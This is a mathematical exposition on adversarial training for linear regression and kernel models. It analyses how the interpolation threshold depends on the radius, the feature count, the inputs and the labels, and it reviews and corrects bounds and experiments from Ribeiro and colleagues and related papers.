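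The training error looks different on a logarithmic scale, where it drops almost vertically near δ̄. Lowering the radius from 0.60 to 0.56, a change of 7%, divides the error by about 1,800. Each further tenfold reduction in the distance to δ̄ divides it by about 100, and at δ̄ itself the error is zero, up to the solver's rounding error. For ridge regression, the training error at small λ is proportional to λ², so with both axes logarithmic its curve is a straight line that keeps falling as λ shrinks.

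The transition is therefore abrupt in the sense that the error is exactly zero on one side of a positive radius and positive on the other, but neither the error nor the model need jump at that radius.

The training error jumps at δ̄ only if some model that does not fit the data exactly has the same adversarial training loss there as the interpolator. Without such a model, the solutions just above δ̄ approach an exact fit as the radius decreases to δ̄, so their training error approaches zero. If there is such a model, the training error jumps because, as soon as the radius exceeds δ̄, the model with the smaller norm has the lower loss, since a larger perturbation increases its loss by less.

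Other models rarely tie with the interpolator. The adversarial objective is the sum of δ²G² and the variance of the absolute residuals, where G is the norm plus a penalty on the absolute residuals. The interpolator minimizes both terms, and its variance is zero. A model that ties with it must also minimize both, so it has to miss every label by the same amount. At δ̄, however, the penalty per unit of error equals the largest absolute value among the entries of α̂, so missing a sample with a smaller entry raises the penalty by more than it lowers the norm. A tie is therefore possible only if all entries of α̂ have the same absolute value.

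A single sample always meets this condition. The three-sample example also meets it, with α̂ = (1, 1, 1) and δ̄ = δ₀ = 1/3, so the model goes straight from an exact fit to zero. The same happens with two perpendicular inputs if both labels are 1, since then δ̄ = δ₀ = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707, and the training error jumps from 0 to 1. For ℓ2 attacks, any model that ties with the interpolator must be a scaled-down copy of it, so a jump also requires all labels to have the same absolute value, which almost never happens when the labels contain continuous random noise.

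A continuous transition can be narrow enough to look like a jump. For perpendicular inputs of length 1, the ratio of δ₀ to δ̄ under ℓ2 attacks equals the largest absolute label divided by the mean absolute label. With labels 1 and 2, the ratio is 4/3. With labels 1 and 1.01, the whole change from an exact fit to the zero model happens between radii of about 0.7036 and 0.7071. An experiment that tests radii 1% apart could miss it.

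## How the threshold grows with the number of features

Adding features usually raises the interpolation threshold δ̄. Ribeiro and colleagues first saw signs of this in 2022, before they had the exact formula. They fixed the perturbation radius at 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 or 0.01 and added independent Gaussian features to a regression with 100 samples. The training error dropped abruptly as the number of features grew, so they suspected that δ̄ had risen past the radius.

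The lower bounds available at the time did not show this growth. One depended on the smallest nonzero entry of X, which shrinks as X gets wider because more entries mean more chances of one near zero. Among 12,000 standard Gaussian numbers, the smallest is typically about 0.0001 in absolute value, and among 1.2 million it is about 0.000001. The other bound, for ℓ2 attacks, stayed constant.

In 2023 Ribeiro and colleagues computed δ̄ itself. They fixed the number of samples at 60, increased the number of features, and plotted 1% of the typical input norm alongside the threshold for comparison. They did this for four kinds of data:

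- independent Gaussian features
- features that are all noisy readings of one hidden variable
- random Fourier features, which are cosines of random combinations of the ten variables in the diabetes data
- random subsets of the wheat genome

The threshold grew relative to the input norm in all four cases. It seemed to fall in absolute terms only with the random Fourier features, where the input norm fell even faster. Ribeiro and colleagues gave no growth rate, but their formula implies one for Gaussian features.

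### ℓ2 attacks

For ℓ2 attacks, the threshold depends on the inputs only through K = XXᵀ, the matrix of inner products between training inputs. Suppose the features are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. Each diagonal entry of K is a sum of p squares and is close to p. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of p products with random signs, which mostly cancel and leave something of order √p. When p is far above n, K is therefore close to p times the identity matrix, and the threshold becomes

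$$\bar\delta\approx\sqrt p\,\frac{\|y\|_2}{n\,\max_i|y_i|} .$$

If the labels are Gaussian as well, with standard deviation s, then ‖y‖₂ is about s√n and the largest label is about s√(2 ln n). The scale s cancels:

$$\bar\delta\approx\sqrt{\frac{p}{2n\ln n}} .$$

With 60 samples, this gives 0.64, 2.0 and 6.4 for 200, 2,000 and 20,000 features. The estimate for 200 features is poor because the matrix K is not yet close to a multiple of the identity. If it were, the eigenvalues of K/p would all be close to 1, but they range from about 0.2 to 2.4. At p = 20,000 they lie between 0.89 and 1.11.

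Random matrix theory supplies a correction. In *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections*, Bach (2023) reviews a result that, for features like these, the trace of K⁻¹ tends to n/(p − n) when n and p grow in a fixed ratio. Suppose the labels are pure noise, unrelated to the inputs. The squared norm of the interpolator, yᵀK⁻¹y, is then about s²n/(p − n). Differentiating Bach's formula with respect to the ridge penalty also gives the squared length of K⁻¹y, which is about s²np/(p − n)³. Its n entries behave like Gaussian numbers, so the largest is again about √(2 ln n) times the typical one. Putting these into the threshold formula gives

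$$\bar\delta\approx\Bigl(1-\frac np\Bigr)\sqrt{\frac{p}{2n\ln n}} .$$

The table compares the two estimates for 60 samples. The last column divides the corrected estimate by √p, the typical length of an input.

| Features p | Simple estimate | Corrected estimate | Corrected estimate / √p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| 200 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.032 |
| 2,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.044 |
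| 20,000 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 0.045 |

These values are still rough, and all are about a tenth too low because √(2 ln n) overstates the largest of 60 Gaussian numbers. Labels with a real signal also behave differently when p is close to n. If a fixed linear function of the features generates the labels without noise, the factor 1 − n/p becomes √(1 − n/p), and the estimate at p = 200 rises to 0.53.

Growth like √p does not depend on Gaussian labels, however. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that, for ℓ2 attacks, nδ̄ is at least the smallest singular value of X and at most √p times the largest. (The singular values of X are the square roots of the eigenvalues of K.) Their upper bound would allow δ̄ to grow in proportion to p, but it is looser than it needs to be. The factor √p comes from comparing the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the vector of predictions, which has only n entries, so √n is enough. For Gaussian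 features the singular values lie roughly between √p − √n and √p + √n, and therefore, approximately,

$$\frac{\sqrt p-\sqrt n}{n}\;\le\;\bar\delta\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt p+\sqrt n}{\sqrt n} .$$

With 60 samples, this puts the threshold between 0.11 and 2.8 at p = 200 features, and between 2.2 and 19 at p = 20,000. These ranges are wide, but both ends grow like √p whatever the labels are.

### Why the threshold collapses near p = n

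As p falls towards n, the smallest singular value falls almost to zero, and the threshold falls with it. A small singular value means that some weighted sum of the training inputs nearly cancels, which is hard to avoid when n vectors lie in a space of barely more than n dimensions. Let u be the vector of weights, scaled to length 1, and let σ be the length of the weighted sum Xᵀu.

The same weighted sum of the labels, uᵀy, has no reason to cancel if the labels are noisy. An exact fit has to produce uᵀy from a combination of inputs of length σ, so its coefficients must have norm at least |uᵀy|/σ. When σ is small enough for this one direction to dominate, the norm of the interpolator is close to that value. The sample weights K⁻¹y grow faster, like 1/σ². The threshold is the norm divided by n times the largest weight, which leaves

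$$\bar\delta\approx\frac{\sigma}{n\,\max_i|u_i|} .$$

The result no longer depends on the labels. When p is close to n, fitting the labels exactly requires such a large norm that accepting a tiny error on one label reduces it greatly, which is worthwhile even against a weak adversary. With 60 samples, reducing the number of features from 200 to 70 lowers the corrected estimate from 0.45 to 0.05. At p = n, X is normally still invertible, so the threshold is tiny but not zero.

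The double-descent peak in test error at p = n has the same cause: the interpolator needs very large coefficients to fit the noise.

### Absolute and relative growth

A threshold of 6.4 is small compared with a typical input, even though each feature has a standard deviation of only 1. An input with 20,000 such features has a typical length of 141, so a shift of length 6.4 is 4.5% of it. Spread evenly across the features, the shift moves each one by 0.045 standard deviations.

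Dividing the corrected estimate by √p gives

$$\frac{\bar\delta}{\sqrt p}\approx\frac{1-n/p}{\sqrt{2n\ln n}} ,$$

which levels off as p grows. With 60 samples the limit is 0.045. Going from 2,000 to 20,000 features more than triples the absolute threshold but raises the relative one by only about 3%. For Gaussian features, then, most of the relative growth is recovery from the collapse near p = n. After that the threshold keeps rising mainly because the inputs get longer.

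The hidden-variable and wheat data should follow the same pattern, with different constants. If each new feature is statistically similar to the earlier ones, it adds about as much to each inner product as they did, and K/p approaches a fixed matrix. The ℓ2 threshold and the length of the inputs then both grow like √p.

Adding samples lowers the threshold. At p = 20,000, the estimate falls from 6.4 with 60 samples to 2.7 with 240. If features and samples grow together, so that p/n stays fixed, the absolute threshold changes slowly, because only the factor √(2 ln n) still varies. The relative threshold keeps falling, and with ten features per sample it goes from about 4% of the input length for 60 samples to about 0.3% for 6,000.

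By the formula, the limiting value 1/√(2n ln n) falls below the 1% reference line once there are more than about 750 samples, or nearer 900 with a more accurate value for the largest label. Beyond that point, no number of independent Gaussian features raises the ℓ2 threshold for Gaussian labels above 1% of the input length, so the comparison with 60 samples is favourable.

Adding a feature can lower the threshold. For two perpendicular inputs of length 1, both with label 1, the threshold δ̄ is 0.707. Suppose a third feature equals 2 for the first sample and 0 for the second. The matrix K changes from the identity to a diagonal matrix with entries 5 and 1, the sample weights become 0.2 and 1, and the threshold drops to √1.2/2 ≈ 0.55. The new feature makes the first label easy to fit but doesn't help with the second, so the fit now depends mostly on the second sample. The threshold typically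 grows with p when many similar features are added, but it doesn't always.

### ℓ∞ attacks

An ℓ∞ attack can shift every feature by the full radius at once, so a model gains much less by spreading its predictions over more features. The threshold therefore grows far more slowly.

To see how slowly, start from a bound that Ribeiro and colleagues prove for every norm:

$$\bar\delta\le\frac{\|y\|_1}{n\,\|\hat\beta\|_*} .$$

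This is the earlier test of shrinking all the coefficients together. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, the mean absolute label, ‖y‖₁/n, is about s√(2/π), or 0.80s. The remaining step is to find the smallest ℓ1 norm of coefficients that fit pure noise.

The dual problem gives a quick answer. The vector y/‖Xᵀy‖∞ satisfies its constraint and so gives a lower bound on the norm:

$$\|\hat\beta\|_1\ge\frac{\|y\|_2^2}{\|X^\top y\|_\infty} .$$

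Each entry of Xᵀy is the inner product of one feature with the labels. For Gaussian features that are independent of the labels, it is a Gaussian number with standard deviation ‖y‖₂, and the largest of p such numbers is about ‖y‖₂√(2 ln p). The norm is therefore at least about s√(n/(2 ln p)), which puts a ceiling on the threshold:

$$\bar\delta\lesssim\frac{2}{\sqrt\pi}\sqrt{\frac{\ln p}{n}}\approx1.13\sqrt{\frac{\ln p}{n}} .$$

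With 60 samples, increasing the number of features p from 200 to 20,000 raises the ceiling by 37%, from about 0.34 to 0.46, while the simple ℓ2 estimate rises tenfold. The logarithm appears because a minimum-ℓ1 fit relies on the few features that happen to correlate with the noise. With more features, the best match is closer, but it improves very slowly as p grows.

A sharper version would replace ln p with ln(p/n). Wang, Donhauser and Yang (2021), in *Tight bounds for minimum l1-norm interpolation of noisy data*, prove that with high probability some exact fit to the noise has ℓ1 norm at most a bound with leading term s√(n/(2 ln(p/n))). They use a Gaussian comparison theorem to reduce the random problem to a simpler one, then evaluate a candidate solution with about n nonzero coefficients. If the smallest norm is this large, the ceiling becomes 1.13√(ln(p/n)/n), or about 0.16, 0.27 and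 0.35 at 200, 2,000 and 20,000 features.

The ceiling on δ̄ is conditional because it requires a lower bound on the norm. Wang and colleagues prove only an upper bound and argue informally that it is tight. Their theorem also requires p to lie between a constant multiple of n and an exponential in n^(1/5), with constants they do not specify, so the figures for 60 samples are a rough guide at best.

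*Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* approaches the same norm geometrically. The columns of X and their negatives are the corners of a random polytope, and the smallest ℓ1 norm that fits y is the factor by which this polytope must grow or shrink to have y on its boundary. The paper gives a sharp asymptotic form for this factor's expected value. It also bounds the factor's variance, relative to its mean, by a quantity of order 1/(n ln²(p/n)), so different datasets of the same size should have very similar norms.

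The threshold probably lies well below the ceiling, because it depends on the largest entry of the dual vector α̂ rather than on an average. A rough calculation suggests that α̂ is nearly proportional to the labels when ln(p/n) is large, as it is for ℓ2 attacks. The estimated threshold is then √(ln(p/n)/(n ln n)), or about 0.12 at p = 2,000 and 0.15 at p = 20,000 for 60 samples.

The threshold grows slowly, but still faster than the largest coordinate of an input, which is the natural scale for an ℓ∞ attack. For Gaussian features, this coordinate is about √(2 ln p). The estimated threshold rises from 3.1% of it at 2,000 features to 3.5% at 20,000. This ratio approaches the same limit of 4.5% as for the ℓ2 threshold, but much more slowly.

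The ℓ∞ case also explains why the threshold falls with random Fourier features. Each feature is √(2/p) times a cosine, so no coordinate exceeds √(2/p). Another bound from Ribeiro and colleagues, valid for any labels, shows that under ℓ∞ attacks δ̄ is at most the largest mean absolute value of any feature. The threshold therefore cannot exceed √(2/p), and it approaches zero as p grows. With this scaling, the largest coordinate shrinks while the ℓ1 norm of the inputs grows like √p, although Ribeiro and colleagues explain the fall by saying that the ℓ1 norm decreases.

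The Euclidean length of these inputs stays close to 1, and their inner products approach the values of a Gaussian kernel, a fixed measure of similarity between the original data points. The ℓ2 threshold should therefore approach a positive constant, provided the limiting kernel matrix is invertible.

### A fixed input and more projections

In all these comparisons, changing p also changes the data, a weakness that Ribeiro and colleagues point out themselves. A model with 200 features receives different inputs from one with 2,000, so their adversaries also attack different inputs. An attack of radius 1 is severe for one model and milder for the other. Bach makes a similar objection to earlier work on double descent, noting that most of the linear-regression analysis by Hastie and colleagues compares different prediction problems.

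Bach's alternative keeps the prediction problem fixed and varies p, the number of random projections of the input that the model receives. For an input x with d coordinates, these projections form the vector Sx, where S is a random p × d matrix. Bach proves that double descent still occurs, with the peak where p equals the number of samples.

Ribeiro and colleagues, with Bach among them, adapted this model to adversarial training. The entries of S are random signs, and the adversary perturbs x before the projection. A perturbation Δx changes the prediction by Δxᵀ(Sᵀβ), so the dual norm now applies to Sᵀβ:

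$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl(|y_i-x_i^\top S^\top\beta|+\delta\|S^\top\beta\|_*\bigr)^2 .$$

Below a positive threshold, the solution is the exact fit with the smallest ‖Sᵀβ‖\*. The threshold is again 1/(n max|α̂ᵢ|), but the dual problem changes. In the published version, the dual constraint is ‖PXᵀα‖ ≤ 1, where P is the orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by the rows of S.

For ℓ2 attacks, Gaussian inputs and pure-noise labels, the threshold in this model has exactly the same distribution as in the earlier model with p Gaussian features, because projecting independent Gaussian coordinates onto a p-dimensional space leaves p independent Gaussian coordinates. Unlike in the earlier model, the typical input length does not grow with p. It is 31.6 in the published experiment, where d is 1,000. With 60 samples, the corrected estimate rises from 0.45 at p = 200 to 1.34 at p = 1,000, or from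 1.4% to 4.2% of that length. Ribeiro and colleagues plot their ℓ2 thresholds for this model on a scale of about 0.5 to 1.5.

The threshold therefore grows like √p even when the input is fixed, because a model given more projections of the input can fit the same labels while responding less to perturbations. The growth stops at p = d, where the projections determine the whole input and more projections add no information.

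The published constraint does not hold in general for ℓ∞ attacks. Suppose there is one sample x = (1, 0) with label 1 and a single projection, S = (2, 1). A model with coefficient b predicts 2b, so the exact fit has b = 0.5 and Sᵀβ = (1, 0.5), with ℓ1 norm 1.5. At radius 0.7 its adversarial error is (0.7 × 1.5)² ≈ 1.10, higher than the zero model's error of 1. The true threshold is 2/3, but the published formula gives 0.8, because Px = (0.8, 0.4) and α̂ = 1.25.

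The error arises because the dual problem allows Xᵀα to be shifted by any vector perpendicular to the rows of S before its norm is measured. For the ℓ2 norm, the shift that minimises the norm gives PXᵀα, but for the ℓ∞ norm another shift can give a smaller norm. In the example, the best shift turns (α, 0) into (2α/3, 2α/3), which gives α̂ = 1.5 and the correct threshold. Computing ℓ∞ thresholds for this model with p below d therefore requires minimising over these shifts instead of using P.

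## How the inputs and labels set the threshold

Two datasets with the same numbers of samples and features can have very different interpolation thresholds. In the main example below, changing only the labels of two fixed inputs moves the ℓ2 threshold from 0.034 to 1.45.

### Rescaling the data

Multiplying every label by the same nonzero constant leaves δ̄ unchanged. Multiplying every candidate model's coefficients by that constant as well multiplies all adversarial errors by its square, so the ranking of the models stays the same. δ̄ therefore doesn't depend on the units of the labels or, when the labels are pure noise, on their variance.

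Multiplying every input by a positive constant c multiplies δ̄ by c, because the perturbation radius is measured in the same units as the inputs. A threshold of 0.5 is large for inputs of length 1 but negligible for inputs of length 1,000.

Other changes to the inputs affect the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ thresholds differently. Rotating the feature space leaves the ℓ2 threshold unchanged, because it preserves the inner products between inputs, but it can change the ℓ∞ threshold. For a single sample, the threshold is the size of its input in the attack's norm. The input (1, 0) has an ℓ∞ threshold of 1, which falls to 0.71 after a 45-degree rotation. Duplicating every feature multiplies the ℓ2 threshold by √2 but doesn't affect the ℓ∞ threshold, because the copies only repeat constraints already in the dual problem.

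### The range that the inputs allow

Unless all labels are zero, the dual vector satisfies ‖Xᵀα̂‖ = 1, since otherwise scaling it up would increase α̂ᵀy. The formula for the threshold can therefore be written as

$$\bar\delta=\frac{\|X^\top\hat\alpha\|}{n\,\max_i|\hat\alpha_i|} .$$

The threshold is the size of a weighted sum of the training inputs, divided by n. The weights are the entries of α̂, scaled so that the largest is 1 in absolute value. The threshold is high when the weighted inputs reinforce each other and low when they nearly cancel.

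Bounds in terms of singular values follow directly. A vector of n weights whose largest is 1 has a length between 1 and √n, and multiplying by Xᵀ stretches it by a factor between the smallest singular value σₙ and the largest, σ₁. For ℓ2 attacks this gives the bounds already applied to Gaussian features:

$$\sigma_n\le n\bar\delta\le\sqrt n\,\sigma_1 .$$

The largest coordinate of a vector with p entries is at most its length and at least its length divided by √p, so for ℓ∞ attacks

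$$\frac{\sigma_n}{\sqrt p}\le n\bar\delta\le\sqrt n\,\sigma_1 .$$

Ribeiro and colleagues again use the looser factor √p on the right-hand side. Replacing it with √n makes the bound eight times tighter for the largest wheat problem.

These bounds don't depend on the labels, so they must hold for every possible set of labels. For ℓ2 attacks we also know the exact range of thresholds, because any set of weights w is the right one for some labels, namely y = Kw, where K = XXᵀ. The highest threshold that labels can produce is 1/n times the length of the longest sum formed by adding or subtracting each input once. The lowest is 1/n times the length of the shortest weighted sum in which the largest weight is 1. So if one input almost equals a combination of the others with weights no larger than 1, some labels give a threshold close to zero.

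### Two nearly parallel inputs

Take the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 1.1). With two samples and two features, only one exact fit exists. Adding a third feature that is zero for both samples would make the model overparameterised without changing the thresholds below.

The singular values are about 2.05 and 0.049, so the bounds put the ℓ2 threshold between 0.024 and 1.45. The exact range is 0.034 to 1.45. The table shows where the thresholds for four sets of labels fall in this range. The sample weights are the entries of K⁻¹y, which apply to ℓ2 attacks.

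| Labels | Sample weights | Exact fit | ℓ2 norm | δ̄ for ℓ2 attacks | δ̄ for ℓ∞ attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1 | 431, −410 | (21, −20) | 29 | 0.034 | 0.024 |
| 1, 1 | 11, −10 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.045 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1.05 | 0.5, 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| 4.1, 4.31 | 1, 1 | (2, 2.1) | 2.9 | 1.45 | 0.5 |

Opposite labels on nearly identical inputs require very large coefficients that almost cancel. Such labels are close to the worst case for these inputs. A similar limit on δ̄ holds for any dataset and any attack norm. If two inputs are a distance d apart and their labels differ by g, the coefficients of every exact fit have a dual norm of at least g/d. Since δ̄ is at most the mean absolute label divided by the norm of the interpolator, it is at most d/g times the mean absolute label, which is 0.05 here.

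The second row is more surprising. The labels agree and the exact fit has norm 1, yet the ℓ2 threshold is hardly higher than with opposite labels. The sample weights explain this. For ℓ2 attacks, the weight of a sample equals

$$(K^{-1}y)_i=\frac{y_i-\text{prediction for sample } i \text{ from the other samples}}{d_i^2} ,$$

where the prediction comes from the minimum-norm fit to the other samples and dᵢ is the distance from input i to the space that the other inputs span. Fitted alone, the first sample with label 1 gives coefficients (0.5, 0.5), which predict 1.05 for the second input. The label there is 1, so the fit has to correct the prediction by −0.05. It can only do so along the small part of the second input that the first does not share, whose squared length is 0.005. The weight is therefore −0.05/0.005 = −10.

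In the third row the second label equals 1.05, the value predicted from the first sample, so no correction is needed and the second sample has weight zero. The threshold is half of what it would be for the first sample alone, because the training objective averages over two samples. In the last row both samples have the same weight, and the threshold reaches its maximum.

Up to scale, the labels in the last two rows are almost the same. Dividing 4.1 and 4.31 by 4.1 gives 1 and about 1.0512, so raising the second label by 0.12% doubles the threshold. Larger changes to the second label lower the ℓ2 threshold, to 0.18 with labels 1 and 1.06 and to 0.14 with labels 1 and 1.04. Subtracting the mean from the labels, a routine step before fitting a regression, has an even larger effect here. It turns the labels 1 and 1.05 into −0.025 and 0.025, which are proportional to 1 and −1, and lowers the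 threshold from 0.71 to 0.034.

### The price of a smaller norm

A low threshold, then, does not require an interpolator with a large norm. What matters is how much norm the model can save for a given amount of error. An inequality in the appendix of Ribeiro and colleagues expresses this. They assume that some true coefficients β generated the labels, with added noise. When the interpolator β̂ has a larger norm than β, their inequality rearranges to

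$$\bar\delta\le\frac{\text{mean absolute noise}}{\|\hat\beta\|_*-\|\beta\|_*} .$$

The derivation works for any coefficient vector β with a smaller dual norm than the interpolator, not only the true one, with the residuals of β in place of the noise. Each such vector gives an upper bound on the threshold, equal to its mean absolute error divided by the difference between the two dual norms. The smallest of these bounds equals the threshold, because the interpolator is optimal exactly when no such vector has a smaller value of G, the sum of the norm and the penalty on absolute residuals introduced earlier.

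For the labels 1 and 1, the model (0.5, 0.5) has a mean absolute error of 0.025 and an ℓ2 norm 0.29 smaller than that of the exact fit, so the threshold is at most 0.085. The zero model has a mean absolute error of 1 and a norm smaller by 1, which gives a weaker upper bound of 1. Models closer to the exact fit lower the bound to 0.045.

Under ℓ∞ attacks, the same alternative has no advantage, because the vectors (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both have ℓ1 norm 1. Accepting an error of 0.05 does not reduce the norm, so the threshold is 0.5 instead of 0.045. It stays at 0.5 in the last two rows. The ℓ∞ dual problem is a linear program, and its solution normally stays at the same corner of the allowed region when the labels change slightly. The ℓ∞ threshold is therefore constant over whole regions of label values and changes only at their boundaries. The ℓ2 threshold varies continuously with the labels,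 and very steeply when inputs are nearly parallel.

### The 2022 bound on the same data

The nearly parallel inputs are also a counterexample to the simple bound in the 2022 preprint by Ribeiro and colleagues. According to this bound, adversarial training interpolates at every radius below the smallest nonzero entry of X, which is 1 here whatever the labels. But with labels 1 and −1 and an ℓ2 attack of radius 0.5, the exact fit has an adversarial training error of (0.5 × 29)² ≈ 210, while the zero model has an error of 1. The true threshold is about 30 times smaller than the bound, a much wider gap than in the three-sample counterexample given earlier. The preprint's bound for ℓ2 attacks, which is based on an orthonormal basis, fails too. If the basis starts with the direction of the first input, this bound is 0.071, about twice the threshold.

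The mistake is in the claim, made for each sample separately, that zero is a subgradient of |yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ| + δ‖β‖\* wherever the model fits that sample, provided δ is no larger than any entry of xᵢ. For zero to be a subgradient, a single number ρᵢ between −1 and 1 has to satisfy ρᵢxᵢ + δg = 0, where g is a subgradient of the norm. The condition on δ makes the equation solvable for each coordinate separately, but different coordinates can need different values of ρᵢ. In the example, g is (21, −20)/29 and the first input is (1, 1). The first coordinate needs a negative ρ and the second a positive one, so no single value works. The later proof avoids this problem because it only requires the subgradients to cancel when averaged over all samples.

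The Gaussian simulations were unlikely to reveal the error, because the smallest entry of X was far below the threshold and the bound just looked conservative. The error is easier to see with the wheat data, where each feature records whether a nucleotide differs from a reference genome. If the features are coded as 0 and 1, the bound implies that ℓ∞ training interpolates at every radius below 1. But the ℓ∞ threshold cannot exceed the largest mean absolute value of any feature, which here is the share of training plants that carry the most common variant. The bound is therefore wrong unless every training plant carries that variant.

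Dividing the smallest entry by n would not fix the bound, because it would still give 0.5 for the nearly parallel inputs. A guarantee that uses only the inputs must account for how nearly they cancel, as σₙ/n does for ℓ2 attacks. When the labels are known, the exact formula from 2023 is better.

### Kernels

Kernel methods extend the same calculation to nonlinear functions. They map each input x to a feature vector φ(x), which may have infinitely many entries, and fit a function f that is linear in those features. The user computes only the kernel k(x, x′), which is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′) and measures how similar the two inputs are, and never φ(x) itself. The norm of f in the space of these functions, ‖f‖, replaces the ℓ2 norm of the coefficients.

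An adversary who perturbs x can change f(x) in complicated ways, and finding the worst perturbation is generally intractable. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* instead lets the adversary add any vector of norm at most δ to φ(x). The prediction then changes by at most δ‖f‖, and the loss has the familiar form

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl(|y_i-f(x_i)|+\delta\|f\|\bigr)^2 .$$

In feature-perturbed training, any part of f perpendicular to the feature vectors of the training inputs increases the norm without changing a training prediction. The best f is therefore a weighted sum of the functions k(xᵢ, ·), and the problem depends on the inputs only through the n × n kernel matrix K, with entries k(xᵢ, xⱼ). If K is invertible, the earlier ℓ2 formula for δ̄ holds with K in place of XXᵀ, and training returns the minimum-norm interpolator at every positive radius up to δ̄.

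The Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖₂²), gives an invertible matrix whenever the training inputs are all different, so an exact fit exists. The formula also gives the constant that the ℓ2 threshold of random Fourier features approaches as the number of features grows.

The Gaussian kernel is normalised, meaning that k(x, x) = 1 and every feature vector has length 1. The average of n such vectors, with any signs, has length at most 1, so δ̄ never exceeds 1. Where it falls below that depends on the width of the kernel. If γ is so large that the kernel is almost zero between different inputs, K is close to the identity matrix and

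$$\bar\delta\approx\frac{\|y\|_2}{n\,\max_i|y_i|}\le\frac1{\sqrt n} .$$

Labels of equal absolute value reach the upper limit. For Gaussian labels, the estimate is 1/√(2n ln n). Many independent Gaussian features give the same limit, measured relative to the length of the input. In both cases, the training inputs are almost perpendicular. The default radius in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* also shrinks like 1/√n, so whether it lies below the threshold can depend on constants.

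A wider kernel can raise or lower the threshold, depending on the labels. Let two inputs have kernel value κ. With labels 1 and 1 the threshold is √((1 + κ)/2), and with labels 1 and −1 it is √((1 − κ)/2). Both are 0.71 for a very narrow kernel. At κ = 0.99 they are 0.997 and 0.071, because the two feature vectors are nearly parallel. At this width, labels that agree only roughly behave more like opposite labels than equal ones, and labels 1 and 1.2 give a threshold of 0.085. Noisy labels on similar inputs therefore lead to a low threshold when the kernel is wide.

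### From feature perturbations to input perturbations

The kernel threshold concerns changes to features, but real adversaries change inputs. The kernel distance, which is the length of φ(x + Δx) − φ(x), relates the two. If this distance is at most δ, the feature adversary can reproduce the effect of the input shift Δx exactly. It can also choose many shifts that correspond to no input. For every function f, the feature-perturbed loss is therefore at least as large as the worst loss that input shifts with kernel distance at most δ can cause, so a small feature-perturbed loss guarantees a small loss under those input attacks.

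For a linear kernel the two radii are equal. For the Gaussian kernel the squared kernel distance is 2 − 2exp(−γ‖Δx‖₂²), and for δ below √2 the guarantee covers shifts up to

$$\|\Delta x\|_2\le\sqrt{\frac1\gamma\ln\frac{2}{2-\delta^2}} .$$

*Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* prints δ instead of δ² in the radius formula because its derivation equates the kernel distance with its square. The difference matters at small radii. With γ = 1 and δ = 0.1, the correct radius is 0.071, but the printed formula gives 0.23. A shift of length 0.23 moves the feature vector by 0.32, more than three times the feature adversary's limit of 0.1. The same correction applies to the paper's radii for the exponential and Laplacian kernels.

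The guarantee can be very conservative. For a single training sample with label 1, the minimum-norm interpolator is a bump of height 1 centred on the training input. With δ = 0.1, the feature adversary lowers the prediction by 0.1, but the strongest input attack of the matching length lowers it by only 0.005, because the top of the bump is flat. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, call the feature-space bounds in earlier work on kernel classifiers "often over-conservative" for this kind of reason. They instead penalise the gradient of f at each training input, which approximates the effect of a small input attack. They describe adversarial training of kernel machines as an open problem.

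The kernel threshold does not carry over to training on input perturbations. With a Gaussian kernel, the input-perturbed loss alone has no minimiser when the radius is small enough that the balls of allowed perturbations around different training inputs do not overlap. Functions in the Gaussian space can come arbitrarily close to the value yᵢ throughout the ball around each xᵢ, so they can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. They cannot reach zero unless all labels are zero, because the only function in this space that is constant on a ball is the zero function. Better fits need larger and larger norms, and the minimum-norm interpolator is not optimal at any of these radii. In the kernel result, a small norm is worthwhile because the feature adversary's power grows with ‖f‖.

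This may partly explain a result in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* on the Abalone regression benchmark. Under an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.1 on the inputs, the model trained with feature radius 0.1 explained 30% of the variance in the test labels. Two models trained directly on input perturbations had R² scores of −0.14 and −0.11, and kernel ridge regression tuned by cross-validation scored −0.16, all worse than predicting the mean. On clean data, the feature-trained model explained 38% of the variance, against 57% for the other three. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the feature-perturbed problem is easier to optimise.

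## Experiments that show the transition

Ribeiro and colleagues looked for the transition by lowering the radius on fixed data and by adding features at a fixed radius. Both experiments need a solver that can distinguish zero training error from a very small error, which is difficult close to the threshold.

### Lowering the radius

In their main 2023 experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues generated 60 samples with 200 independent Gaussian features of variance 1. The labels were a linear function of the features plus Gaussian noise. They trained models over a range of attack radii δ, repeated this on five random datasets, and plotted the median training error and its quartiles against 1/δ, so the attack gets weaker from left to right. For both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, the error dropped abruptly at the value of δ̄ computed from the dual problem. For ridge regression and the Lasso, it declined gradually.

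The plots put 1/δ and 1/λ on the same axis, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. The ℓ2 adversarial loss contains a ridge penalty with λ = δ², so a radius of δ = 0.1 corresponds to λ = 0.01, but on the plots it lines up with λ = 0.1, a penalty ten times stronger.

For this design, the formulas given earlier give an ℓ2 threshold δ̄ near 0.5 and a zero-solution radius δ₀ near 2.3. Lowering the radius by a factor of about five is therefore enough to take the model from predictions that don't depend on the inputs to fitting every label.

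The theorem is proved, so the match between the drop and δ̄ mainly confirms that the code agrees with the formula, to within the spacing of the radii. Ribeiro and colleagues used the same experimental design in 2022, but they could mark only their lower bounds on the plot.

The same drop at δ̄ appeared in the 2023 experiments on the hidden-variable and random Fourier data. In the hidden-variable data, the hidden variable also determined the labels, up to noise. If z is the vector of the hidden variable's values across samples, the inner-product matrix K is roughly p(I + zzᵀ) when p is well above n. All the features carry z, so the model can fit the part of the labels that depends on z with very small coefficients. The label noise then mostly determines the sample weights, and the ℓ2 threshold should be close to the one for pure-noise labels on independent features. The transition also appeared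 in the preprint, which had used a version with 20 hidden variables and much weaker label noise.

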